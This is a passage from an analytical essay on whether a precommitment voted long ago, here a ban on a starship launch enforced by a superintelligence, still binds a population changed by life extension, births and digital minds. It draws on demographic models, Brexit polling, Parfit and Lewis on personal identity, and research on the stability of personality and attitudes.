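People now die much later than they did in Buffon's France, so the term would be longer. Suppose that everybody lives to 80 and that there are equal numbers of people at every age. The adults then range evenly from 21 to 80, and half of them have less than 29 and a half years to live, so the term is about 30 years. After the first nine years, 15 per cent of the adults would be dead. The political analyst Kellner, in *The majority opposed to Brexit has reached eight million*, estimates that about 5 million of the 33.5 million people who voted in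 Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union had died nine years later, which is also about 15 per cent. A full life table for a particular country would probably change the 30 years by a few years either way, because real deaths are spread over many ages and real populations have bulges such as the baby boom.

Jefferson's term ends when most of the lawmakers have died. In his society, this is also when the survivors stop being a majority of the living adults, because the number of adults never changes. He therefore had no reason to say which event mattered to him. In a population that does not age, the two events can be more than a thousand years apart.

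### Why the death rate drops out

Suppose that ageing has ended. People still die in accidents and from the occasional disease, but the risk is the same at 30 as at 3,000. Let m be the fraction of people who die each year, and let b be the number of new members who join each year for every existing member. If N people were entitled to take part in the first vote, the number of them still alive after t years is

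N × e^(−mt)

where e, about 2.718, is the number that turns a steady yearly rate into a cumulative change. The whole population gains members at the rate b and loses them at the rate m, so after t years it has grown or shrunk to

N × e^((b − m)t)

Dividing the survivors by the whole population gives the survivor share:

e^(−bt)

The death rate cancels out because deaths that fall equally on everyone remove authorisers and newcomers in the same proportion. Only the addition of newcomers lowers the authorisers' share. Prettner (2012), in *Population aging and endogenous economic growth*, reached the same result while building an economic model, where the share of the population born in a given year depends on the birth rate, not the death rate.

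If m is 0.05 per cent a year, one person in every 2,000 dies each year and the average lifespan is 2,000 years. That is not a high estimate among people who expect ageing to end. In a speculative essay on a world without ageing, Beren (2025) expects an average of at least several thousand years, even before anyone makes backup copies of minds.

A plausible value for b is 1 per cent. More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* quotes Olshansky, who told the US President's Council on Bioethics in 2002 that the birth rate might settle at roughly ten per thousand if death stopped altogether. Olshansky put the resulting doubling time at about 80 years, though steady compounding at exactly 1 per cent gives 69. In a population without deaths, newcomers equal the original members in number when the population has doubled.

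| Years after the vote | Authorisers still alive | Their share of the population if b is 1% | Their share if births only replace deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 97% | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | 37% | 95% |
| 500 | 78% | 0.7% | 78% |
| 1,390 | 50% | about one in a million | 50% |

At the second vote, a hundred years after the first, 95 per cent of the people who could have voted on the ban would still be alive, but they would make up only 37 per cent of the electorate. Defenders of the ban could point out that nearly everyone who authorised it is still alive, while those demanding the launch could reply that most current voters had no part in it. The last column describes a population in which births exactly balance deaths, as in Jefferson's society, so the two percentages remain equal.

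Jefferson's rule, under which a law expires when most of its makers are dead, would keep the ban in force for about 1,390 years. In the five-hundredth year, more than 99 per cent of voters would never have had a say in it. Jefferson devised the rule so that the living would not have to obey the dead, but here nearly all the living would have to obey a small number of their elders. Anyone who shares his purpose should therefore look at the survivor share instead.

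Even that share may overstate support for the ban, because it counts everyone who was entitled to vote, including those who voted against. Suppose that a fraction p of the electorate backed the ban and that none of them changes their mind. Their share after t years is p × e^(−bt), which drops to a half after ln(2p)/b years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With b at 1 per cent, supporters keep their majority for 59 years if they began as 90 per cent of the electorate, 18 years if they began as 60 per cent, and only four if they began as 52 per cent. After that, newcomers and the original opponents could together outvote them, though the newcomers may not want to. A civilisation that hopes to rely on its first voters for a long time therefore gains more from a large initial majority than from better medicine.

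### What ending ageing does change

Life extension still affects the survivor share. The death rate cancels out only when everyone faces the same risk of dying, and Prettner notes that his result depends on this. At present the risk is far from equal, because the people who authorised an old decision are older than those who have joined since, and ageing kills them first.

In the sketch with 80-year lives, one new adult arrives each year for every 59 already there, a rate of 1.7 per cent, and the authorisers lose their majority after about 30 years. If ageing ended and newcomers kept arriving at that rate, the authorisers would lose their majority after 41 years. After a century they would still have 18 per cent of the votes, whereas with 80-year lives they would have none. Reducing accidental deaths, even to zero, would keep more authorisers alive but would not increase their share.

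Slower medical progress would leave much less of the original population alive. Vaupel and Gowan (1985), in *Passage to Methuselah*, projected the population of the United States from 1980 to 2080 on three assumptions about death rates, keeping fertility at its 1980 level and leaving out migration. Without migration, everyone aged 100 or more in 2080 must have been in the 1980 population, so the number of centenarians is also the number of survivors from 1980. If death rates stayed the same, there would be about 210,000 centenarians in a population of 206 million, or 0.1 per cent. If death rates fell by 2 per cent a year at every age, they would be about an eighth of their 1980 level by 2080, and there would be nearly 19 million centenarians in a population of 286 million, or a little under 7 per cent. All but about 400,000 of them would have been under 25 in 1980.

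A one-off breakthrough that halved death rates in 2000 would have achieved even less by 2080 than the steady decline. Vaupel and Gowan add that if death ended tomorrow, a century would still pass before there were many 200-year-olds. They thought society would have time to adjust. A society that had just adopted a ban would likewise have time to revise the voting rules before its survivors became an unusual class.

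### Thirteen doublings

Digital minds could make all these periods much shorter. Suppose that a million of them exist, that each has a vote, and that their number doubles every year. After 13 years there would be about 8.2 billion of them, enough to outnumber eight billion human voters. Human births and deaths would hardly affect the result over so short a period.

The timing of the crossing depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting number. If the number of digital minds doubles every year, starting with a thousand instead of a million delays the crossing by ten years. Starting with a million, the crossing takes 13 months at one doubling a month and 65 years at one every five years, which is about as long as human births would take at 1 per cent a year. Each mind needs hardware and electricity, so the doubling must eventually slow. But if yearly doubling lasted 20 years,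 there would be about 130 digital minds for every human, and the original authorisers would have less than 1 per cent of the votes while nearly all of them were still alive.

This calculation gives every running mind a vote, including copies. Whether each copy should count is a separate question, but it matters a great deal because voters who made a mistake about whom to admit could be a minority before the next census. With human reproduction, they would have decades to notice the mistake.

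### When births run down

The formula for the survivor share also assumes that new members keep arriving at the same rate for ever. This is reasonable over a century, but in the 1,390 years it takes for half of the authorisers to die, a population growing at 0.95 per cent a year would reach more than 500,000 times its original size. A civilisation that had forbidden starships would find it hard to support that many members.

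Births might instead decline, and the best-known projection of a population without ageing assumes that they would. In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010) started from Sweden's 2005 population and held fertility at that year's level. With no ageing after 60, the population grew by only 22 per cent in a hundred years, from 9.1 million to 11.0 million. The two demographers explain in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* that if women have fewer than two children on average, each generation is smaller than the last, so the total approaches an upper limit even when hardly anyone dies.

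The same reasoning sets a minimum for the survivors' share. Suppose a generation of 100 people will never die, and each woman has 1.6 children. The next generation has 80 members, the one after that 64, and so on, and all the generations together add up to 500. The first 100 people would always have at least a fifth of the votes. At one child per woman, the total approaches 200, so the newcomers would never outnumber the original generation. A real electorate contains several generations at once, some of whom have already finished having children, so its minimum would be higher.

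*Long-term population projections* gives a way to estimate the lowest share the original population would fall to worldwide. If global fertility stays below replacement, fewer than about 26 billion more people will ever be born. If everyone alive today and everyone born later lived for ever, today's eight billion would end up as roughly a quarter of the total. But the projection assumes ordinary lifespans, as did the Swedish fertility figures, and women who did not age might not stop at one or two children. Even a woman who had only one child a century would have twenty in 2,000 years. With equal numbers of men and women, that pace means a b of 0.5 per cent, and the authorisers would lose their majority after about 139 years. Whether they keep a permanent share of the votes depends on whether people who live for centuries aim for a fixed number of children or keep having them.

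Gavrilov and Gavrilova studied overpopulation and did not ask how many of the Swedes of 2005 would still be alive in 2105, but More's summary of their scenarios allows a rough estimate. He reports that without ageing after 60, the median lifespan would rise from 84 to 134 years for men and from 88 to 180 for women. That implies a yearly death rate after 60 of about 0.8 per cent for men and 0.5 per cent for women. At those rates, a little over half of the Swedes of 2005 would be alive a century later, and they would make up between 40 and 50 per cent of the population. That share is higher than the 37 per cent in the table because the Swedes have so few children, even though they die much faster.

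The result also depends on how many people take the treatment. In another of More's scenarios, only a tenth of the population stops ageing, and the total falls by 28 per cent. The survivors from 2005 would be about 8 per cent of the population. If the treatment were expensive, or if some religions forbade it, they would not be representative of the people who had voted. In a third scenario, 10 per cent of people accept the treatment at first, another 1 per cent join them each year, and 5 per cent always refuse. The population still shrinks by 13.5 per cent.

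### Generations that accumulate

So far every survivor has counted for one vote, but survivors may have much more power than their share of the vote. Beren describes a world in which generations "accrete rather than replace" one another. People in senior posts would have no reason to retire, and they would never have to leave their money to anyone. He expects whichever generation holds the best jobs and the most property when ageing ends to keep both.

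Compound interest is central to Beren's argument. Large fortunes seldom grow for many generations today, because taxes reduce them and heirs tend to be worse at managing money than the relatives who made it. Someone who was still managing their own fortune after a thousand years would avoid both inheritance tax and incompetent heirs. Index funds, which spread money across a whole market, have also made it much easier to keep a fortune without particular skill. Beren imagines that anybody over a thousand might in effect be a billionaire compared with a growing population of younger people, who would have to work and save for a very long time to catch up.

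The picture assumes a human economy much like the present one, and he thinks a world with superintelligence is far more likely to be stranger. If the economy grew much faster than the return on savings, old fortunes would matter less. But even a modest advantage for incumbents would affect the two votes. After a hundred years the first voters might have 37 per cent of the votes and most of the newspapers, universities and seats on electoral commissions. A second vote that upheld the ban would then be weaker evidence of what the whole population wanted than the tally suggested.

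Beren expects old institutions in such a world to change mainly by losing importance to new ones. For example, younger people who could not get into the old universities might found their own. The younger voters in the launch case could set up a new parliament, but not a rival to the superintelligence.

He guesses that AGI will arrive in 5 to 15 years and that treatments for ageing, held up by slow trials, will reach most people 10 to 20 years after that. If the first vote took place soon after the system was built, the authorisers would keep dying at the usual rate until the treatments came. In the sketch with 80-year lives, the oldest third of them would be dead after 20 years. If old and young had voted differently, the ban might never have had majority support among the survivors.

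### A ledger from Brexit

Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016, by 17.4 million votes to 16.1 million, is a close parallel. Pollsters have asked about the same question ever since, which makes it possible to separate the effect of turnover in the electorate from the effect of people changing their minds. The referendum cannot show how a precommitment would fare, because nothing stopped a later majority from reversing it.

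Nine years after the vote, Kellner, a former president of the polling company YouGov who favours closer ties with the EU, estimated how the electorate and its views had changed. More than six million Britons had died since the vote. He assumed that five million of them had voted in it, splitting 64 to 36 for Leave, as people over 65 did. Another six million had reached voting age. They favoured rejoining by five to one, and he assumed that half of them would turn out. YouGov's polls suggested that 29 per cent of Leave voters now wanted to rejoin and 8 per cent of Remain voters wanted to stay out.

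| Millions of votes | Remain or rejoin | Leave or stay out | Shift in the margin towards Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result in 2016 | 16.1 | 17.4 | |
| Deaths | −1.8 | −3.2 | 1.4 |
| New voters | +2.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Switchers | +4.1 − 1.1 | +1.1 − 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Nine years later | 19.8 | 11.7 | 9.4 in total |

Leave's lead of 1.3 million had become a lead of 8.1 million for rejoining, a shift of 9.4 million. Deaths and new voters account for 3.4 million of that, or 36 per cent, and people who switched sides account for the rest. Counting surviving 2016 voters by how they voted then, Kellner estimated 14.3 million for Remain and 14.2 million for Leave, though he thought it safer to call this a dead heat. By his estimate, deaths alone had removed Leave's majority among these voters.

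If everyone who voted in 2016 had switched at the same rates, and nobody had died or come of age, the majority would still have reversed, with 19.9 million for rejoining and 13.6 million for staying out, a lead of 6.2 million. This assumes that the people who died would have changed their minds as often as those who lived, which is doubtful because most of those who died were old. But even if none of them had switched, rejoining would lead by 4.7 million. Turnover alone would also have reversed the result, turning Leave's lead of 1.3 million into a Remain lead of 2.1 million. Either process could reverse the result because the vote was so close. A vote of 60 to 40 would have left a margin of 6.7 million, about twice the shift that turnover produced in nine years.

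The weakness of this exercise is that it assumes people would have held the same opinions in a country without turnover. Voters argue with their children, and parties change their messages to win over new voters, which affects everybody else. A Britain in which nobody had turned 18 since 2016 would have had a different argument about Brexit, and perhaps fewer switchers. The subtraction can show how much of the change deaths and new voters account for, but not how the survivors would have voted on their own.

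*Will support for Brexit become extinct?*, by Frese, Härkönen and Hix of the European University Institute, gives another estimate. YouGov regularly asked whether Britain had been right or wrong to leave, and between August 2016 and November 2022 the share answering "right" fell from 46 to 32 per cent. To see how far the polls would have moved if nobody had changed their mind, the researchers kept each birth cohort's opinions as they were in 2016 and changed only the cohorts' sizes. Turnover alone explained about 35 per cent of the fall.

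The agreement with the 36 per cent from Kellner's figures is partly luck, since one estimate concerns votes over nine years and the other concerns opinions over six. In both, though, most of the change comes from people who altered their views. Frese and colleagues found that those people were unevenly spread across generations, and that voters born in 1954 or earlier supported Brexit about as much in 2022 as they had just after the referendum. A treatment for ageing might make these older voters easier to persuade if their views held steady because their minds had aged, but if the cause was the times they grew up in, keeping them alive would also keep their opinions in the electorate.

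The ledger also shows who would be revoking the decision. On Kellner's figures, 19.8 million people would vote to rejoin, of whom 17.3 million had voted in 2016 and 2.5 million were new. Nearly nine in ten had therefore taken part in the original decision, but most of these had been on the losing side. Only 4.1 million had voted for Brexit and changed their minds, and only they resemble Ulysses asking his crew to untie him. Even if most of the people who demand a launch are survivors of the original population, they could be the same mixture of converts and old opponents.

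Leave voters who turned against Brexit had evidence of its effects. Kellner notes that few of them called it a mistake until it took full effect in 2021, and that the number rose as the costs became clear. Those who judged it a failure mostly mentioned damage to the economy and the extra money for the health service that never came. Voters living under a launch ban would get no such evidence, because a ban that worked would look much the same whether the danger had been real or imaginary.

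Regret does not always lead to a demand for reversal. Kellner (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, reports that 58 per cent of the public now think Britain was wrong to leave and 29 per cent that it was right. When YouGov asked in July 2025 whether Britain should rejoin, 54 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Support fell to 36 per cent and opposition rose to 45 per cent when YouGov told people that rejoining might mean giving up exemptions such as those Britain had before 2016 from the euro and the Schengen area of passport-free travel. Only 59 per cent of Remain voters still wanted to rejoin.

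King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026) found similar reluctance in a survey of 2,245 adults in May 2026. A second referendum within five years was supported by 48 per cent and opposed by 27 per cent. Asked to choose, 52 per cent preferred full control over immigration to a closer relationship with the EU, slightly fewer than the 55 per cent in 2016. Yet 53 per cent of the same sample would let EU citizens live and work in Britain in return for access to the single market. Which side had the majority, and by how much, depended on how the question described the trade-off.

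Counting the revoking population in the launch case raises the same problem. Many people might agree that the ban had been a mistake, but fewer might want a launch under the proposed scheme for dividing the stars, with whatever their own country would have to give up for it. The relevant numbers are how many people would order that launch and how many of them had once voted to forbid it.

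## Judging whether very long-lived people are still the ones who agreed

Suppose a woman votes for the ban at 30 and demands the launch at 530. Her name is on the electoral roll both times, so she counts towards the survivor share. But by 530 she may not remember the vote or feel any of the fear that led her to cast it. It is then doubtful whether the person asking for release is the one who agreed to the ban, or somebody else with her name and body.

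She and millions of others her age might instead think at 530 exactly what they thought at 30, and the ban might last because none of them ever reconsiders it.

### The Russian who expected to lose his ideals

*Later selves and moral principles*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), gives the best-known argument that a person can outlive her own commitments. Parfit uses "psychological connectedness" for the direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an earlier intention carried out, or a character trait present at both times. Psychological continuity is a chain of such links. An old man may remember nothing of a day in his childhood, but he is continuous with the boy who lived through it if on every day in between he remembered the day before.

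Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thought that these two relations are all that is important in personal identity. He compared a person to a nation. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once we know how much its people and political system changed, there is nothing left to discover. On the rival view, which he called the Simple View, any future person must be either wholly me or wholly someone else, however much has changed.

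Parfit extended his view of identity to promises by assuming that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly give it less weight. Most people accept this about families, and think they owe less to a distant cousin than to a sister. By the same reasoning, a promise may bind a man less when he is only weakly connected to the self who made it, and perhaps not at all when the connection is very weak. Parfit claimed only that his view of identity makes this conclusion more plausible. He allowed that later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children do from their parents.

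His example is a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

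Parfit thought the wife could reasonably refuse, but her reason differs from that of Ulysses's crew. They could refuse Ulysses because temptation had clouded his judgement, as addiction clouds the judgement of a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold. The Russian is thinking clearly, and most people believe that a man of sound mind can always release someone from a promise she made to him. The wife can therefore think herself still bound only if she believes that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that he is no longer there to release her.

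If the first voters feared losing their ideals as well as their self-control, the superintelligence is in the same position as the wife in Parfit's example. Parfit noted that when one person changes faster than the other, the slower one may feel committed to the faster one's earlier self. A system whose goals never change would be the extreme case. It could listen to a lucid, well-informed 530-year-old survivor and conclude that the voter who could have released it from its commitment had ceased to exist centuries earlier.

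In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replied that Parfit had applied only half of his own theory. The wife relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can waive it. But Parfit also held that a self cannot bind other selves by its promises, so the young Russian had no right to give away land that would belong to his middle-aged successor. He could give away only what he himself would inherit, so the question of revoking the gift would never arise.

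The same objection applies to the ban. If the 530-year-old survivor is too different from the 30-year-old voter to release the superintelligence, she is also too different to be bound by the vote. Like Jefferson's living generation, she is ruled by someone who is gone. The voter's consent then binds her no more than it binds a newcomer, and gives her no special power of release.

Beck added that twenty years or so would have changed the wife too, perhaps enough to end her own obligation. A superintelligence with fixed goals would avoid this difficulty in her place. It would still face another problem Beck raised, which is that a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, traits and projects. If he keeps part of his connection to the young man, he presumably also keeps part of his right to release his wife, and nobody can say how much connection he needs to release her.

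### Methuselah and the 137-year limit

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the American philosopher David Lewis considered a life of many centuries, using the example of the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969. Lewis supposed that Methuselah's new memories crowd out the old ones and his character drifts, until hardly anything links the old man to the young one. To make the case definite, Lewis arbitrarily stipulated that moments of this life more than 137 years apart lack the mental relation that matters for survival.

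Lewis believed that what matters in survival is mental continuity and connectedness, and also that it is identity (NYU seminar handout, *Lewis*, 2001). To keep both claims, he had to say that two stages of a life belong to the same person exactly when they are mentally related in the right way, so Methuselah's body houses a long series of overlapping persons, each lasting 137 years.

On Lewis's view, a 500-year-old who voted for the ban at 30 did not authorise it at all, because her vote was 470 years ago, more than three times the limit. A hundred years after the vote, a survivor still shares a person with the voter she once was. After two hundred years, she shares a person with herself at the hundred-year mark, but no single person includes both her and the voter. If the 500-year-old had reaffirmed the ban a hundred years ago, she would share a person with someone who had agreed to it,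 so renewed consent would have a value that it lacks in a life of normal length.

Lewis tried to reduce the oddity by counting stages rather than persons, so that anyone who meets Methuselah meets one man, who would presumably have one vote. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that this does not save the view. The standard psychological theory requires only continuity, so an unbroken chain of psychological connections would make the 500-year-old the same person as the voter even if no memory or intention had lasted from the first vote. The limit would also be a bad rule in practice, because memories would fade gradually, and faster in some people than in others, so no single age could mark when a survivor lost her standing.

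### Debts that outlast a character

Many people will reply that obligations belong to the person, however little connects her with her past. Someone who takes out a 300-year mortgage still owes the money after 200 years, even if she has forgotten why she wanted the house. Otherwise nobody would lend to her. Promises are useful because other people can rely on them after the promisor's outlook has changed. Beck noted that if a self can bind only itself, nobody can sincerely make a long-term promise, including a promise to marry.

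Guilt seems to last in the same way. John Locke thought that people who forget their crimes deserve no punishment for them, a view Peter Geach called morally repugnant. Parfit accepted that forgetting is probably not enough, but thought that a change of character might be enough. He suggested treating a convict with few links to his criminal past like a sane accomplice, who deserves less punishment the less he had to do with the crime. Many legal systems stop prosecuting some offences after a number of years, though Parfit recognised that they have other reasons for this.

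The reply is most convincing when somebody else has given something up. The lender parted with money, and a change in the borrower's character does not return it. Nobody else gives anything up for a private resolution, so a man who vowed at 20 to become a concert pianist wrongs nobody by giving up the piano at 400.

The ban could be a resolution, a bargain, or both. A voter who feared her own ambition was making a resolution, which may stop binding her as she changes. If she also accepted the ban in exchange for her rivals' restraint, she owes them the same restraint, even if she forgets the bargain. Parfit's theory gives her rivals some protection, since he thought that people can ask for promises that cover all their later selves. Her living rivals can release her from the bargain. If every surviving party to it wants the launch, the only remaining obligations are to the dead and to people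 who have joined since.

Anyone who holds that obligations belong to the person should hold that the right to release people from them does too. On this view, the 530-year-old survivor is fully bound by her vote and has a full share in any decision to undo it. She cannot deny being the person who voted when the ban frustrates her and then claim a voter's authority to lift it.

### How much people change in sixty years

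Psychologists usually measure the stability of personality by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept the same place relative to the others, and a correlation of 0 means the first score does not help predict the second.

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in adolescence and 50 years later. The average correlation across traits was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.31 means that a teenager who was more sociable than most had about a 60 per cent chance of being more sociable than most in her sixties. The average level of each trait also moved by about half a standard deviation, generally towards greater maturity. The correlations don't measure this change, because if everyone becomes more responsible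 by the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett et al., 2016) covered an even longer period. Around 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics, including perseverance and stability of moods. About 63 years later, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. None of the six characteristics showed a statistically significant positive correlation between the early and later ratings. A model that allowed for differences between kinds of rater gave a coefficient of 0.26 for stability of moods and one of 0.22, with borderline significance, for conscientiousness.

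The study does not establish that these Scots had become different people. Damian and colleagues object that it used a single question for each characteristic and different judges at the two ages. At 77, people's self-ratings correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by friends and relatives, so a change of judge lowers the figures even when the person stays the same.

Harris and colleagues also describe several earlier studies, and the comparison suggests that age at the first test matters as well as the time between tests.

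| Age at first test | Second test | People tested twice | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12, teachers' ratings | About 40 years later, own ratings | 799 Hawaiians | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| About 14, teachers' ratings | At about 77, own and others' ratings | 174 Scots | None significantly above zero |
| About 16, own ratings | 50 years later, own ratings | 1,795 Americans | 0.23 on average |
| About 22 | At about 67 | Harvard graduates | 0.19 to 0.38 |
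| About 47 | At about 77 | 99 men | 0.28 to 0.74 |

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies and found a similar effect of age when they held the gap between tests at 6.7 years. The average correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. The personality of someone who voted for the ban at 60 would probably change less over the following decades than that of someone who voted at 18.

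These studies measure only part of what Parfit meant by connectedness, because they cover character traits but not memories or intentions. A survivor whose temperament had changed completely might still clearly remember the first vote and why she had feared a race.

### Guessing one's own future

Anyone who makes a permanent commitment has to guess how much they will change, and people seem to underestimate it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some predicted how much they would change in the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed in the past ten. People of 30, for example, predicted less change by 40 than people of 40 reported since 30. They found this gap for personality, values and preferences.

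In one of their experiments, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago play in the coming week. The first voters might overvalue their current preferences in the same way, and give up the stars through a permanent ban that they will not want later.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the research relied on people's memories of themselves instead of records of actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing their results with those of 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Those adults' two sets of scores agreed at 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, present and remembered personalities agreed at 0.51, and present and predicted personalities at 0.65. The comparison is rough,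 since the two groups took different tests, but it suggests that people remember past change fairly accurately and underestimate future change.

Someone may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Her best guess for each trait could then be her present score, even though she doesn't expect to stay exactly the same. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. The gap remained, though the question is vague.

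### From decades to centuries

Nobody has tested the same person a century apart, and the existing figures are compatible with very different forecasts. If the corrected correlation of 0.31 over 50 years reflects steady decay, it will fall to 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.10, after a hundred years and to practically nothing after five hundred. But Damian and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Fraley and Roberts, in which uncorrected correlations level off at about 0.20 because lasting influences such as genes keep people partly the same. In that case, a woman's personality at 30 would predict her personality at 530 nearly as well as a teenager's predicts hers at 66. Fifty years of data are not enough to show which forecast is right, and the data behind the model covered no more than 30 years.

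Long lives would also follow a different timetable from ordinary ones. Much of the change in these studies happens as teenagers become adults, which people do only once. Some may come from failing health in old age, which a treatment for ageing would prevent. But someone who lived a thousand years might raise several families and train for a dozen professions, and each might change her as much as leaving school did. Nobody knows how much a healthy brain could remember of events 400 years earlier. Lewis stipulated that new memories would push out old ones, but no experiment has shown this.

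### People who have made up their minds

Research on opinions raises the opposite worry. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tests whether people who change an answer keep the new one. It uses the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times, about two years apart. If people keep their new answers, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If their answers only vary around a settled opinion, the first two should predict the third equally well.

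Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change in about 40 per cent of the 183 items on attitudes and behaviour, and very little in most of the rest. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to obtain a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview, and 147 did. Only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the total, seem to have changed their minds permanently.

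*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analysed the same items with a different method, taking each group of respondents separately. A model of settled opinions fitted the data better than a model with lasting change in 71 per cent of the 536 resulting cases. The model with lasting change fitted better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive.

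Adults can still revise their views when an issue becomes prominent. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, and many of the Britons who voted for Brexit later turned against it. Small changes also add up over a long life, so someone whose views look settled over four years could still change greatly over four hundred. If 1 per cent of people permanently changed their minds every two years, and everyone were equally likely to do so, about 40 per cent would have changed at least once after a century and 92 per cent after five centuries. This probably overstates the effect, because the same few people may do much of the changing. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), a meta-analysis, also found that people change persistently as they move through life, though by much less than they differ from one another.

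### Waiting for the incumbents to die

If most adults keep the opinions they formed when young, public opinion changes largely because the young replace the old. In a society that stopped ageing, new people would still arrive, but the old would no longer die of age. MacAskill treats immortality as a possible cause of lock-in for this reason. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had made a related argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) about dictators such as Franco and Castro. Their societies had no way to remove them, so political change had to wait until they died, and longer lives would mean longer waits. A launch ban could last in the same way if the people who voted for it still controlled what went to a vote, even if the superintelligence never refused an order.

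The life sciences offer some evidence that powerful people keep newcomers out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field in the life sciences when one of its stars dies early. The star's collaborators publish less in the field afterwards, while scientists who had never worked with the star publish markedly more. In the working-paper version, which covers 452 such deaths, output from non-collaborators rises by 8.6 per cent on average. The additional papers draw on different earlier research and are unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers discourage outsiders from entering, and concluded that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long".

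The outsiders were alive before the star died, and many of them could presumably have contributed sooner. Their arrival therefore shows that a death can open a field even when nobody in it changes their mind. It doesn't show whether a star's retirement would have done as much good, or what would happen if stars never died, because outsiders who knew that waiting was pointless might found new fields instead.

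Defenders of long life can point out that ending death would not by itself cause stagnation. If births continued at a steady rate, newcomers would eventually outnumber the surviving original voters, and the old could then block change only if they held power out of proportion to their numbers. A society could limit that power through fixed terms of office and mandatory retirement from senior posts. Such rules work only where someone can enforce them, which is doubtful under a dictator, and they don't reduce the incumbents' votes or private wealth.

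Generational turnover removes people who understand why a safeguard exists as well as people who cling to a mistake. A generation that has never feared a race for the stars might drop the ban out of ignorance. People who expected to be alive in 500 years would also have a stronger personal reason to care what happened then. These points show that turnover can introduce new errors, but not that a society without turnover would correct the errors it already has.

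### What a treatment for ageing would leave in place

Old people may resist change because their brains have aged, because they hold positions they want to keep, or because they formed their opinions long ago. A treatment for ageing would address only the first of these causes.

Ageing brains may not be the main obstacle to change. On several questions, including whether other people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change among people aged 30 or younger and none among older people. Old age cannot explain why opinions settle by 30, and a treatment that kept people biologically 30 might preserve those opinions too. But of the 108 items with any sign of lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on eight of those older people changed more. Old age can also change people. Harris and colleagues suggest that declining abilities and altered circumstances may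 partly explain why they found so little stability between ages 14 and 77. If so, ending ageing would remove one cause of change.

The star scientists whom Azoulay and colleagues studied died prematurely, so senility probably doesn't explain the barriers to entering their fields. Better health would have let them stay longer. A term limit could have made them step down, but it can't change what people believe. People might one day deliberately alter their own convictions, but then it would be even less clear that they were still the people who agreed to the ban.

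### A demand to launch, or none

If the survivors have changed a great deal, their demand for a launch has about the same authority as one from newcomers. They may have to learn from archives what the first voters feared, like everyone else. The superintelligence also cannot simply treat their request as the temptation those voters predicted, because that prediction was about people with different characters. Continued support for the ban would be more impressive. If people whose interests and temperaments had changed several times still chose the ban whenever they were asked, it would be rather like several generations independently reaching the same conclusion.

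Survivors who have hardly changed are plainly the people who agreed, and they have whatever right of release that gives them. If they reversed their position, the change would be unusual enough to need an explanation. Vaisey and Kiley found that the circumstances that cause lasting changes in attitude seem to be rare and mostly limited to major public events. Discovering a cheat-proof way to divide the stars would be such an event, but so would a brilliant campaign by a coalition that intended to launch first. If these survivors never ask for a launch, that is little evidence that the ban is still wise, because they might have kept supporting it whatever they learned.

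If the survivors also hold the important offices, there may be no demand because nobody else can get the question onto a ballot. If younger voters force a demand through despite the office-holders' resistance, that is strong evidence of what the public wants. If the office-holders ask for the launch, the superintelligence has reason to check who would own the spacecraft.

A survivor might also keep her opinion but lose everything that once supported it. At 530 she could favour the ban as firmly as she did at 30, yet remember neither the vote nor the arguments, and no longer have the ambitions that had frightened her. Only that belief would connect her to the person who voted. Her support would still help to keep the ban in force, though she could not explain what the ban was for.

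## Judging whether enhanced people are wiser or only different

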